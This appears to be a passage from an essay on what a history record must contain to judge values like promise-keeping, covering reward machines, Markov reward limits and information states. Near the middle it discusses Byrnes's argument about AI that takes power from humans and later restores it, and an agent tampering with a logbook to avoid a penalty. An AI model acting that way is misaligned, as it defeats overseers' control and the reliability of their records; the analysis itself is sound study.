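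A variation on the loan example shows what a record must contain for the formula to be applied. Suppose Ben borrows the 100 to buy tools because he wants to make a living building chairs. He works for twenty days. In the workshop history, he then sells the chairs for 100 and repays Ann. In the lottery history, nobody wants the chairs, but he wins 100 that same day and repays her with it. Suppose also that the goal is worth 10, the degree of desert is 0.8, and each ten days of work supply half of what success requires. In the workshop history, each ten-day stretch of work has a narrative value of 0.5 × 10 × 0.8 = 4. In the lottery history, the work contributes nothing to the goal, so its narrative value is 0.

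| | Workshop history | Lottery history |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's well-being in each ten-day stretch | 2, 4, 6 | 2, 4, 6 |
| Sum of well-being | 12 | 12 |
| Ben's promise to Ann | kept | kept |
| Source of the 100 | the chairs | a prize |
| Narrative value of the work | 8 | 0 |

The balances, the promise and every level of well-being are the same in both histories. On day 20 the histories are still identical, and nobody can say whether the work will be worth 8 or 0. If Ben's record then contains only a running total of 2 + 4 = 6, it has no entry for the work to revise on day 30.

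Even a list of efforts and successes may not be enough, because the record also has to link each success to its cause. If Ben also spent those twenty days writing songs, a list of chairs, songs and a payment of 100 doesn't show which effort earned the money.

It is also unclear when such an entry can be closed. Ben's failure to sell the chairs might teach him something that makes a later business succeed, and Kauppinen's formula would then give the failed work some value. Velleman even allows that events after a person's death could affect the value of the life. A record of efforts, unlike one of promises, may therefore need to stay detailed for as long as later events could still redeem a failure.

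Not every decision needs this record. Kauppinen discusses a man, Don, who can stay with his wife of twenty years or leave her for a somewhat happier future with someone else. Staying might make his life as a whole better by giving more value to the years they struggled together. Ben Bradley objects that someone who chooses the best available future is hardly imprudent. Kauppinen answers that Don can partly decide how much weight to give his whole life, but that a stronger psychological connection to his past requires more weight. Someone who cared only about the future could decide what to do next without considering what past efforts were for, but a biographer would have to consider it.

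### When a life gains or loses the value

Velleman would leave Ben's levels in the workshop history at 2, 4 and 6 and credit the extra 8 to the whole month. Dorsey and Kauppinen allow later success to change the value of earlier moments. If each stretch of work gains 4, the levels become 6, 8 and 6, and the total is still 20. Dorsey concludes that the importance of a life's shape does not refute the additive view, since one can include the relations between events in the levels before adding them up. He points out that winning a major sports trophy is surely better for someone who trained for years than for someone who wanders into the ceremony and wins by chance.

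In *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, James Brown replies that the trophy example involves only past events. To save the additive view, Dorsey would also need future events to change how well off someone was earlier. Brown imagines a winner who behaves so insufferably at an anniversary party a year later that all his friends desert him. It seems wrong to say that this made him worse off when he received the trophy.

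Brown also argues that Dorsey's proposal undermines the original example. If the equal sums already include the value of relations between events, the additive view implies that the rising and falling lives are equally good. If they don't include it, the true sums may be unequal and there is nothing left to explain. This is a good objection to using the example to support Dorsey's version of the view. For record-keeping, the main difference is that Dorsey's version requires someone to correct the old levels.

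Velleman's extra 8 is puzzling because it benefits Ben without benefiting him at any particular time. In *When the Shape of a Life Matters* (Campbell, 2015), Stephen Campbell doubts that such values make sense. He imagines a trusted source telling you in a note that something very bad for you has happened, but that it is not bad for you at any moment in history. You might reasonably stop worrying. Velleman could answer that you would then be considering only single moments, while people also care about their lives as wholes.

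Campbell distinguishes the shape of particular goods, such as happiness and achievement, from the shape of a person's overall well-being. He thinks a decline in happiness and achievement can be bad for someone at particular times, perhaps throughout life. The shape of overall well-being can't be good or bad for someone at particular times in this way, because the benefit or harm would change the shape. Suppose the exact curve 2, 4, 6 added 1 to well-being at the end. The curve would then be 2, 4, 7, which is no longer the curve that produced the increase. On Campbell's view, then, a record should track the particular goods separately, since a single overall score would already include any benefit or harm from their shape.

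Bramble, in *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, argues the opposite: lifetime well-being is the only kind. Genuine well-being, he says, must be able to matter in itself and give people reasons to act, and only lifetime well-being can do this. If every second and every longer period also counted separately, an eighty-year life of more than 2.5 billion seconds would contain an absurd amount of well-being. He also argues that if later events redeemed a misfortune so completely that it didn't reduce lifetime well-being, we would have no reason to dread it beforehand or regret it afterwards.

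If Bramble is right, Ben's levels of 2, 4 and 6 don't measure anything that matters in itself, and a log of them is useful only as evidence about his whole life. Bramble's claim about dread is hard to accept, though. A patient who faces a month of severe pain seems to have a reason to dread it, even if she knows she will one day believe it changed her life for the better. Velleman can explain this because he thinks people live both from moment to moment and as the subjects of a whole life, and that neither point of view takes priority over the other.

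## Writing a process value as a function of the history

A planner can take a process value into account only if someone writes it in a form that the planner can compute. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, the usual framework is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of states, actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. The agent tries to maximize the expected value of

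r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The reward is normally a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state and action (some definitions add the next state). It can't depend on how the agent reached that state, which is a problem when an action's value depends on an earlier promise. Suppose Ann has 500 and Ben has 300, and Ann gives Ben 100, either as a loan or as a gift. Both then have 400, and Ben can either pay Ann 100 or keep the money. Suppose paying is better by 10 after a loan, but keeping the money is better by 1 after a gift, because handing a gift back is slightly rude. If the state is just the pair of balances, each action gets the same reward in both cases, so no Markov reward can make paying better after the loan and keeping better after the gift.

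### What a Markov reward cannot express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies (a policy is a rule that picks an action in each state), as an ordering of policies, or as an ordering of histories of a fixed length. For each definition, they prove that some tasks, in some environments, have no Markov reward that works.

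One counterexample has two states and two actions. The acceptable policies are the two that choose a different action in each state. Suppose some reward made both policies optimal. In each state, one policy chooses action 1 and the other chooses action 2, so both actions must be optimal there. But then choosing action 1 in both states is also optimal, even though that policy is not acceptable. Another example is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, where the state is the agent's position.

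Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of these sets had no suitable Markov reward, and such failures became more common as the policies within a set became less alike. The failures are therefore not confined to contrived cases, but they do depend on what the state contains. If the state on the grid included the previous move, a reward for repeating it would be enough.

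*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* identifies the condition that such tasks violate. It starts with preferences over histories and over gambles between them. If these satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory, a utility function u represents them, and one can easily turn u into rewards. When step t follows history h, the reward is

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, if the empty history has utility 0. But each reward may depend on everything in h, so whoever issues them may need a complete memory of the past.

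A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which the paper calls temporal γ-indifference. Take two continuations, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires

u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. A shared first step can weaken a preference or erase it, but it can't reverse it. The paper proves that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, represents them.

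In the loan and gift example, let A be paying and B be keeping the money. A is better after the loan and B is better after the gift, so the axiom fails for every γ. The task with two states and two actions also violates it. It is more natural to conclude that the state leaves out something people who keep promises care about than that these people are irrational.

Later results show that Markov rewards cannot express some values even with a better state. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, Skalse and Abate (2024) require a reward to rank all policies correctly, because training often fails to find the best one. A Markov reward would always exist if only a single policy had to rank best and that policy were deterministic and depended only on the current state. Under their stricter requirement, they prove that a Markov reward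 can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. It therefore cannot express an absolute ban on promise-breaking, except in trivial cases, and generally cannot express the goal of maximizing the smaller of two totals, such as Ann's and Ben's.

More memory helps when the value is the smaller of two people's totals, since the best next action may depend on how much each person has already received. It doesn't help with an absolute ban on breaking promises, because a weighted sum always sets an exchange rate between promises and money. A large enough penalty for breaking a promise can still make keeping it the best policy in a particular environment.

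Skalse and Abate also consider requirements about what an agent could do. Ben can satisfy "Ben must always be able to repay" by keeping the money safe and never handing it over. In a known environment, a modeller can list the states from which repayment is still possible and penalize the rest. But no single Markov reward expresses such a requirement in every environment, because the list depends on what Ben could earn or borrow elsewhere.

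### A reward machine for the loan

The usual remedy is to add a small memory to the state. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) credits Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove with the first study of rewards that depend on the agent's whole history. A *reward machine* is a finite-state machine that reads events and issues rewards that depend on what happened earlier. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to bring coffee to an office. The machine changes state when the robot picks up the coffee, and reaching the office earns a reward of 1 only in the new state.

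To build a machine for the loan, a modeller first names the events that matter: Ben borrows the money, Ben repays it, and the deadline passes. A *labelling function* maps each step to the events that occurred in it. Its input must include transfers, because Ann's balance rises by 100 on day 20 in both the repayment history and the windfall history.

The modeller then chooses the machine's states and the moves between them. The loan needs four states: none, owed, kept and broken.

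| Current state | Events | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Ben borrows | owed | 0 |
| owed | Ben repays | kept | 0 |
| owed | the deadline passes and Ben does not repay | broken | −10 |

In all other cases, the machine stays in its current state and the reward is 0. The third row mentions repayment because both events can occur in the same step, and a payment on day 30 still keeps the promise.

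Finally, the machine runs alongside the world. At each step, the agent acts, the world changes, the labelling function lists the events, and the machine moves and issues a reward. If the windfall and Ben's accident both happen on day 20, the two histories look like this:

| | Repayment history | Windfall history |
|---|---|---|
| Ann lends Ben 100 | (400, 400), owed | (400, 400), owed |
| Day 20 | (500, 300), kept | (500, 300), owed |
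| The deadline passes | (500, 300), kept | (500, 300), broken |
| Total reward | 0 | −10 |

The reward depends on the history if the state includes only the two balances, but adding the machine state makes it Markov. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that pairs of world state and machine state form the states of an ordinary Markov decision process, so standard learning methods apply. Ben's policy can repay at (400, 400) when the machine is in state "owed" and keep the money when it is in state "none". A planner that uses macro-actions, such as working until the end of the month, must still send the machine the events that occur within them.

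Giving the agent the machine's rules can also speed up learning. If Ben pays Ann 100 when he owes her nothing, the agent can work out how the machine would have moved if he had owed her the money, and learn from both cases. Toro Icarte and colleagues call such hypothetical cases counterfactual experiences.

The planner will break the promise if doing so gains it more than the penalty of 10, for example if keeping the money is worth 15. Discounting also reduces the penalty for breaking promises with distant deadlines. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, a penalty on day 30 counts for only 0.99³⁰ × 10 ≈ 7.4 on the day of the loan. Someone who thinks a breach is equally bad whenever it happens should not discount this reward.

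### The deadline as a clock event

Balances don't show the date, so the labelling function can't detect the deadline unless the world state includes the day. Without a deadline event, if Ben never paid, the machine would stay in the "owed" state forever and he would avoid the penalty.

Another solution is to give the machine its own clock. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to reward machines, along with rules that reset them and conditions that compare them with fixed numbers. In one example, a taxi has to pick up its passenger before a clock passes 14. For the loan, borrowing resets the clock to 0, repaying while it reads 30 or less moves the machine to kept, and any step after 30 moves it from owed to broken.

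A clock could run forever, but the machine needs only part of its range. Roy and colleagues prove that all readings above the largest number in the rules have the same effect on the machine, so they can share one value. If the clock counts whole days, the loan needs 32 values, one for each reading from 0 to 30 and one for "more than 30".

Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, build time into events by defining them with formulas about how quantities change, such as "payments to Ann reach 100 within 30 days". They prefer formulas that cover short periods, because one that covers a long period may remain undecided for most of an episode. Their method also runs several machines in parallel and adds up their weighted rewards, so each of Ben's loans could have its own machine. But the number of combinations grows quickly,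 and five loans already give 4⁵ = 1,024.

### Tallies of desert

A finite machine can recognize only patterns that a regular expression can describe, so, as Toro Icarte and colleagues point out, it can't count how often a state has occurred. Suppose a machine has 50 states and Ann picks fruit one kilo at a time. There are 51 possible totals from 0 to 50 kilos, so at least two of them must leave the machine in the same state, and it can't distinguish them afterwards.

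Some values that involve quantities avoid this problem. A reward of 1 per kilo requires no memory if the machine issues it as Ann picks the fruit. But deciding on payday whether her wages fit her work requires the total she has picked, and the fit version of desert also requires a tally of what she has received.

If the tally has a limit, a finite machine is enough in principle. Tracking Ann's and Ben's tallies in whole kilos, up to 100 each, would take 101 × 101 = 10,201 states. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (2025) introduces a more compact notation with numerical variables, which translates into an ordinary reward machine if the variables are discrete and bounded. A weight that could be any fractional number of kilos would require infinitely many states.

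If there is no limit, the machine needs a numerical register. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters to a finite machine, whose moves can depend on the counters' values. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) uses monitors with variables, which could hold the amount of each payment. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a memory in which the last item in is the first out. A stack would suit a rule that Ben must always repay his most recent loan first, however many he has. Most promises don't need this much machinery.

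### Noisy rewards and learned machines

So far, the modeller has written the machine by hand. An agent can also infer one from experience, but noisy rewards make this difficult. Ann might rate a kept promise 9 one day and 10 the next. Corazza and colleagues explain that methods designed for exact rewards may then find no machine that fits, or produce a huge one that models each fluctuation as a real difference in reward. Their own method assumes a known bound on the noise and searches for the smallest machine whose average rewards lie within that bound of the observations. It revises the machine when a new observation contradicts it. The agent's policy converges to an optimal one if the noise is small enough that rewards with different averages can be told apart.

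Noise can also affect the events. In *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the reward machine from a description of the task, and a model that interprets images acts as the labelling function. Because the image model makes mistakes, the system keeps a probability for each machine state. This method succeeded more often than earlier reward methods based on such models in all three test domains (grid navigation, robotic manipulation and collecting objects in 3D).

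The same calculation works for the loan. Suppose Ben certainly owes Ann 100, and there is a 50% chance that he pays on day 20. A detector reports 90% of real payments and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. If it reports a payment, the probability that the promise is kept is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95.

If Ben certainly won't pay later, the expected penalty is about 0.5. An agent that must act under uncertainty can sensibly use this average, but a reviewer who later reads only the average couldn't tell whether Ben had paid.

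### Whether utility over histories is empty

If a utility function can depend on the whole history, some utility function will fit anything an agent does. Rohin Shah made this point in 2018, and Steven Byrnes takes it up in *Consequentialism and Corrigibility* (2021). AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that we can always choose a utility function that rates the observed history above all others. Even if Ben breaks every promise he makes, he maximizes some utility function, so on this objection, calling promise-keeping a function of the history explains nothing.

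Byrnes describes a restaurant customer who repeatedly pays a cent to exchange one pizza for another and keeps returning to pizzas he has already traded away. He is wasting money if he cares about which pizza he finally eats, but buying cheap entertainment if he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth. His behaviour alone doesn't show which description is right.

The objection is correct about unrestricted utility functions, but limiting the machine's size rules some of them out. Suppose an event either happens or doesn't on each of thirty days. There are 2³⁰ possible histories, about a billion, and 2 to the power of 2³⁰ ways to approve some and reject the rest. Suppose also that the verdict depends only on the final state of a machine with four states. Each state needs a next state for a day with the event and another for a day without it, which may be the same, so there are 4⁸ possible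 sets of moves. Each final state can count as approved or rejected, which gives at most 4⁸ × 2⁴ = 1,048,576 rules and excludes almost every way of judging the histories.

The limit also affects behaviour, because the same actions are optimal after any two pasts that lead to the same balances, day and machine state. Suppose all three are the same whether or not it rained on day 3, but Ben repays if it rained and refuses if it was dry. This fits the loan machine only if he is indifferent between repaying and refusing. Unlimited counters would weaken this test, because they could record far more of the past.

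The claim that Ben values promises has content only if the modeller fixes the events, the number of states and the rewards before looking at his behaviour. Keeping the machine small is not enough, because a machine with a single state can reward Ben for never repaying anyone, and a machine whose rewards are all 0 makes every policy optimal. A modeller who chose the events afterwards could also invent one to fit whatever Ben did.

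Byrnes draws a different lesson from Shah's point: an agent can care about future states and other things at once. He is writing about AI systems that let people shut them down, and he contrasts "humans will remain in control" with "humans will eventually wind up in control". A plan that takes power from people and later restores it satisfies only the second. A two-state machine could represent the first by moving to "lost" as soon as people lost control and never moving back. Labelling that event is much harder than detecting a payment, and Byrnes considers it an open question how an AI would apply such a concept in unfamiliar situations.

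In the comments on his post, Byrnes considers an agent that cares about what a logbook will contain later. The agent will tamper with the logbook if it can. If it can't, he thinks it makes more sense to describe the agent as caring about the history itself. The same applies to the loan machine. If Ben could change its state from owed to kept without paying, he would avoid the penalty and keep Ann's 100.

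## What must be remembered to predict and what must be remembered to judge

The loan machine records whether Ben still owes Ann money. Someone judging Ben's conduct needs that record, but a bank that only forecasts balances may not. We can find out how much memory each job takes by asking which histories it can safely treat as the same.

### Pasts with the same future

Two pasts are *predictively equivalent* if they give the same probabilities for everything that could happen next, under every course of action. A *predictive statistic* is a summary of the past that forecasts the future as well as the whole past does. It may merge predictively equivalent pasts, but no others.

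This idea is easiest to study in processes that nobody controls and whose probabilities don't change over time. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, group together all pasts that have the same distribution over futures and call each group a *causal state*. A modeller can build these groups in stages, starting by grouping pasts that give the same probabilities for the next observation. The modeller then splits any group whose members give different probabilities for the next two observations, then the next three, and so on, until all members of each group give the same probabilities for futures of every length.

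Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that causal states predict as well as the entire past does, and that any other grouping of pasts that predicts equally well can only subdivide them, apart from pasts with probability zero. *What Is a Macrostate?* therefore describes causal states as the coarsest grouping with full predictive power. They are easy to update because the current causal state and the next observation determine the next causal state. "Causal" here means only that some events regularly follow others, so a causal state need not be a variable that anyone could intervene on.

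The entropy of the causal states measures, in bits, how much memory prediction requires. Two equally likely states take 1 bit, and two states with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 take about 0.47 bits. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) describes this quantity as the minimum information needed to reproduce the process. A simulator with that much memory could produce balances with exactly the right statistics and still have no record of whether Ben repaid Ann.

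Planning also requires predicting what would happen after different actions. *Predictive state representations*, which Baisero and Amato (2021) examine in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, do this using tests. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "Ben asks for 50 and Ann hands it over". Its probability is the chance of making those observations if one takes those actions. Two pasts are predictively equivalent if every test has the same probability after both.

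Shalizi and Crutchfield quote Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary encyclopedia as an example of a classification from which we learn nothing about animals. One of its classes is animals that have just broken a flower vase. That class may be useless for prediction, but the vase's owner would want to know which animal broke it.

### Pasts that deserve the same verdict

Two pasts h and h′ are *evaluatively equivalent* if

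V(h followed by f) = V(h′ followed by f) for every future f.

An *evaluative statistic* is a summary of the past that, together with any future, determines the value of the whole history. The definition does not depend on how probable that future is.

The same construction appears in automata theory, where it is named after John Myhill and Anil Nerode. The only verdicts there are "accept" and "reject", and two pasts, which are beginnings of strings, are equivalent if every future, or ending, leads to the same verdict on both. Equivalent pasts remain equivalent after any shared event e, because e followed by any future f is itself a future. The current class and the next event therefore determine the next class, so the classes can serve as the states of a machine. No machine with fewer states can give every correct verdict, because two pasts from different classes would have to share a state.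 The machine would then give both the same verdict after a future that requires different ones. The same argument applies to numerical values.

By this standard, the loan machine has no unnecessary states when V is the total reward. The total is 0 in "none", "owed" and "kept", and −10 in "broken". If the deadline passes without a payment, the total falls to −10 from "owed" but stays at 0 from "none" and "kept". If Ben borrows and never repays, it falls to −10 from "none" but stays at 0 from "kept", because the machine covers only one loan. So for any two states, some future leads to different totals. With an unlimited tally of picked fruit, each total forms its own class, so no finite machine could handle that version of desert.

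### Neither kind of memory contains the other

An evaluative statistic may merge pasts that a forecaster has to separate. Suppose only the promise matters and Ben has already repaid Ann. In one past he has just lost his job, and in the other he still has it. His future balances have different probabilities in the two cases, so the pasts are not predictively equivalent. But for any given future, such as one in which Ben ends the month with 250, the verdict on the promise is the same whichever past came before it.

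Conversely, two pasts can lead to the same future when only one contains an unpaid debt, so a judge must distinguish them even though a forecaster need not. An agent that has to both forecast and judge must therefore remember which group a past belongs to under each grouping. Combining the two groupings gives a finer one, called their *common refinement*. If Ben may or may not have a job and may or may not owe money, the common refinement has four groups, although the forecaster may need to know only whether he has a job and the judge only whether he owes money.

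The two classes together are also enough to compare plans. The expected value of a plan π after a past h is

Σ P(f | h, π) × V(h followed by f), summed over all futures f.

The predictive class determines every probability in this sum, and the evaluative class determines every value.

Baisero and Amato show how badly an agent can perform when it keeps only the predictive class. In their main example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells. It earns 1 for picking up a load at one end, if it isn't already carrying one, and 1 for delivering the load to the other end. It observes whether it is at the loading end, the unloading end or in between, but not whether it has a load. The agent could work this out from which end it visited last. But carrying a load doesn't affect any later observation, so the predictive state leaves it out.

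The closest approximation to the true reward that uses only the predictive state gives 0.5 at each end, with or without a load. The best policy for this approximate reward is to go to one end and stay there. In the real task, that policy scored 0.6 on average, while the best policy for the true reward scored 4.5 and random actions scored 1.2.

Baisero and Amato examined 63 test problems, most of them from a standard collection, and found 8 whose rewards no linear function of the predictive state could reproduce. They solved six of the eight, and in five of those, planning with the approximate rewards produced a worse policy. When they added the expected rewards of possible futures to the state, the resulting policies matched the best ones in all six. We can infer little from this modest share of problems about how often a predictive state would leave out a promise, since nobody chose the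 problems to represent process values.

### Choosing and assessing

The loan example shows that someone choosing what to do next may need to remember less than someone judging what has happened. The following argument is derived from the definitions above and is not a published result.

On day 25, Ann has 500 and Ben has 300 in both the repayment history and the windfall history. If nobody reacts to breaches and no later observation could reveal where Ann's last 100 came from, every test has the same probability after both histories, so they belong to one predictive class. They belong to different evaluative classes, *discharged* and *still owed*, because if Ben makes no further payment, the final value is 0 in the repayment history and −10 in the windfall history.

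Suppose also that the value falls by 1 if Ben pays Ann 100 pointlessly, because he has already repaid her or because it is too late. The table gives the value of the whole history, depending on what Ben did by day 20 and what he does next. The last two rows assume instead that late compensation removes 6 of the 10 points for the breach.

| Ben's situation | What he does next | He repaid on day 20 | He did not repay | Difference |
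|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 25 | pays Ann 100 by the deadline | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Day 25 | pays nothing | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Day 31 | pays Ann 100 | −1 | −11 | 10 |
| Day 31 | pays nothing | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Day 31, compensation counts | pays Ann 100 | −1 | −4 | 3 |
| Day 31, compensation counts | pays nothing | 0 | −10 | 10 |

On day 25, Ben needs to know whether he has repaid, because he should pay if he hasn't and keep the money if he has. On day 31, if compensation doesn't count, the values after a kept and a broken promise differ by 10 whatever he does, so the difference doesn't affect which option is best. He should pay nothing in either case, and he can forget whether he kept his promise without choosing any worse. An auditor who has to report whether he kept it still needs that information.

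If compensation counts, Ben too needs to remember whether the promise was kept. Paying Ann raises the value from −10 to −4 after a broken promise, but lowers it from 0 to −1 after a kept one. Nozick's principle of rectification likewise requires a chooser to remember past thefts.

A chooser can merge two predictively equivalent pasts if their values differ by the same amount for every possible future, but an assessor can merge them only if that amount is zero. A chooser who doesn't count compensation can therefore merge the states "kept" and "broken" into one state, "closed". The loan machine then has three states and still issues every reward correctly, but nobody can recover the verdict afterwards unless someone recorded the −10 when the machine issued it.

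### Information states

Control theory has a precise account of the memory that a chooser needs. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning*, define an *information state* as a summary of past observations and actions that satisfies two conditions:

- **Sufficient for evaluating reward:** for each action, the summary gives the same expected reward as the whole history.
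- **Sufficient for predicting itself:** for each action, the summary gives the same probabilities for the next summary as the whole history.

The best policy based on an information state, which is a summary of the history, provably does as well as the best policy based on the whole history. The proof works backwards from the last step, where only the immediate reward remains and the summary gives it correctly. One step earlier, an action's value is its expected reward plus the expected value of the next summary. The current summary gives both correctly, and the same reasoning applies at every earlier step.

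An information state can leave out much of what a forecaster would need. Suppose the state of the world has two parts that develop independently once we know the action, and the reward depends only on the first part. The first part is an information state by itself, even though we can't use it to predict the second. Another example is a machine that wears out and that an operator can inspect, repair or replace at a cost. The operator only needs to remember the machine's condition after the last inspection or repair and how much time has passed since then.

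The reward condition keeps the promise in the summary. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) points out that a summary can predict itself trivially. If Ben's record is just the word "loan" whatever happens, anyone can predict tomorrow's record perfectly. According to the paper, a summary that predicts both rewards and observations, and that the agent can update as it goes, is always an information state. An information state is always enough to predict the best return available after each action. Neither statement holds in reverse, so some summaries that support good choices are not information states.

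Subramanian and colleagues also describe their reward condition as sufficiency for "performance evaluation", but the values in their proof add up only present and future rewards, so an information state may not be enough for an assessor judging the past. If compensation doesn't count, the balances, the day and the three-state loan machine together form an information state, even though "closed" doesn't show whether Ben kept his promise. When the value of a history is a sum of rewards, an assessor can fill this gap by keeping a running total. The assessor would need more to tell which of two promises Ben broke, because either breach could produce a total of −10.

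A simple alternative is to keep only the most recent part of the history, but Sinha and Mahajan (2024) note in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* that such a window is not always an information state. Suppose Ben keeps a log of the last seven days of transfers. His repayment to Ann on day 20 is still in the log on day 25 but gone by day 28, when he has to decide whether to pay her without knowing whether he already has.

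### Where the reward comes from

An information state preserves a process value only if someone has already expressed that value as a reward. Subramanian and colleagues assume that the system produces a reward at each step, although their agent's history contains only observations and actions. *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes* (Ronca, Licks and De Giacomo, 2022) instead defines a history as a sequence of actions, observations and rewards, and groups histories that give the same probabilities for the next observation and reward. *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) likewise includes a definition for problems with observable costs.

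Baisero and Amato found the same assumption in earlier work on predictive states, which either took a suitable reward function as given or let the agent observe its rewards. They object that people construct rewards to rank behaviour, and that an agent often has access to its rewards during training but not afterwards. An agent that could see its rewards might also use them to infer hidden facts. In the corridor, for instance, an agent that saw a reward at the loading end would know that it had just picked up a load.

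If Ben can observe the rewards, the two histories on day 25 are no longer predictively equivalent. Without another payment, he will observe a reward of −10 when the deadline passes in the windfall history but not in the repayment history. A predictive statistic now seems to preserve the promise, but only because someone else keeps track of whether he has paid. After the deadline, the −10 is in the past and both histories have the same future rewards, so the statistic may merge them again.

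A summary built for one reward may be useless for another. *Reward-Predictive Clustering* (2022) notes that the agent then has to return to the original, detailed state and learn a new summary. Suppose Ann records only that Ben kept his promise, and later decides that it matters whether he needed a reminder. She can still check their messages, unless she deleted them after making the record.

Some summaries work for only one way of behaving. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) contrasts summaries that predict rewards for any sequence of actions with ones that predict total value under a particular policy. Suppose Ben always pays Ann 100 on day 29, just in case, and unnecessary payments carry no penalty. Under this policy, "discharged" and "still owed" have the same value, so a summary built for it could merge them. If Ben later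 drops the habit, he can't tell from the summary whether he needs to pay.

### When prediction is enough

A predictive statistic preserves a promise if breaking it leaves reliable traces that other people act on. Suppose Ann would agree to a second loan with probability 0.9 if Ben had repaid the first and 0.2 if he hadn't. The test "Ben asks for another loan and Ann agrees" then distinguishes the two pasts. A bank statement would also distinguish them, even if Ben never looked at it, because predictive equivalence covers every action he could take. Baisero and Amato prove a related result that if the outcomes of the tests are varied enough to distinguish every probability distribution over the hidden states, the predictive state always determines the expected reward.

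The traces have to depend on the breach itself. If Ann mistakes the windfall for Ben's repayment, as in the trace test, a predictive statistic would record what she believes. That may be all a lender's forecast requires, but it isn't enough to judge Ben.

Traces can also disappear. Suppose the bank deletes its transfer records after 90 days and nobody remembers the loan. Two pasts that a bank statement could have distinguished on day 60 may be predictively equivalent by day 120. A predictive statistic can then drop the breach, although this doesn't change how good or bad Ben's conduct was on day 30. Anyone relying on prediction therefore needs to know whether traces exist and how long they will last.

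Weak reactions to the past cause trouble in practice. If Ann would agree to a second loan with probability 0.90 after a repayment and 0.89 after a breach, an exact predictive statistic must still separate the two pasts, but a forecaster who ignores differences of up to 0.01 would merge them. Merging them would hardly change the forecasts, but it could make the judgement of Ben wrong by 10.

### What approximate versions guarantee

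Subramanian and colleagues also consider summaries that only approximately satisfy their two conditions. The summary's estimate of the expected reward may be wrong by up to ε at each step, and its prediction of the next summary by up to δ, measured by a distance between probability distributions. From ε and δ they calculate a bound α on the error in any action's value. This bound accumulates over the remaining steps.

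A planner who relies on the summary loses at most 2α compared with the best policy based on the whole history. The bound is 2α because the planner may overrate the chosen action by α and underrate the best one by α.

This guarantee is only useful if the reward error is small. Suppose a summary merges "discharged" and "still owed" on the day of the deadline. Both cases then get the same estimate of the reward if Ben makes no further payment, although the correct figures are 0 and −10. The best single estimate is −5, which is wrong by 5 in both cases. So α is at least 5, and the guaranteed limit on the loss is at least 10, the full penalty for breaking the promise. More accurate forecasts of the balances wouldn't lower either minimum.

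The error limits must also hold for every history, so a low average error in training is not enough. If one loan in a hundred ends in a breach, a model that never predicts a penalty has an average error of only 0.1, but it is off by 10 on each breached loan.

Other work replaces expected rewards with worst cases, which suits people who can list the possible outcomes but don't know their probabilities. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves that the loss is bounded in this setting too. The paper describes its learning example as a toy problem and leaves more realistic tests to future research.

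A bound on the loss from future decisions does not limit the error in judging the past. If compensation doesn't count, the three-state loan machine, together with the balances and the day, has errors of ε = 0 and δ = 0, so someone who uses it to make decisions loses nothing. But an auditor who finds only the word "closed" and has to guess the verdict could still be wrong by 10.

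## Choosing causal variables that average over time

The loan machine still moves one day at a time, but many causal claims have no dates. "Borrowing raises debt" doesn't specify which month's borrowing raises which month's debt, or for how long. *Temporal coarse-graining* replaces variables at single moments with variables that describe periods, such as a monthly average or the level at which something settles. The resulting model can satisfy the consistency condition and still lose a process value, depending on what it omits about the path.

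Suppose Ben now borrows from Ann every month. X(t) is the amount he borrows in month t, and Y(t) is his debt at the start of that month, both in hundreds above or below their averages. He repays half of his existing debt each month, and his borrowing habits partly carry over from one month to the next:

X(t+1) = αX(t) + noise

Y(t+1) = βX(t) + γY(t) + noise

Here α = 0.5, β = 1 and γ = 0.5. Everything Ben borrows in one month therefore counts towards his debt at the start of the next, along with half of what he already owed.

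### Models of where a system settles

The simplest timeless model describes an equilibrium. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that such a model is exact for linear systems under three conditions. The noise must take a single random value and keep it forever, disturbances must die out so that the system settles, and every allowed intervention must hold a variable at a fixed value for all time. To find the equilibrium, we set next month's debt equal to this month's, which gives Y = βX + γY + noise, or

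Y = (βX + noise) / (1 − γ) = 2X + 2 × noise.
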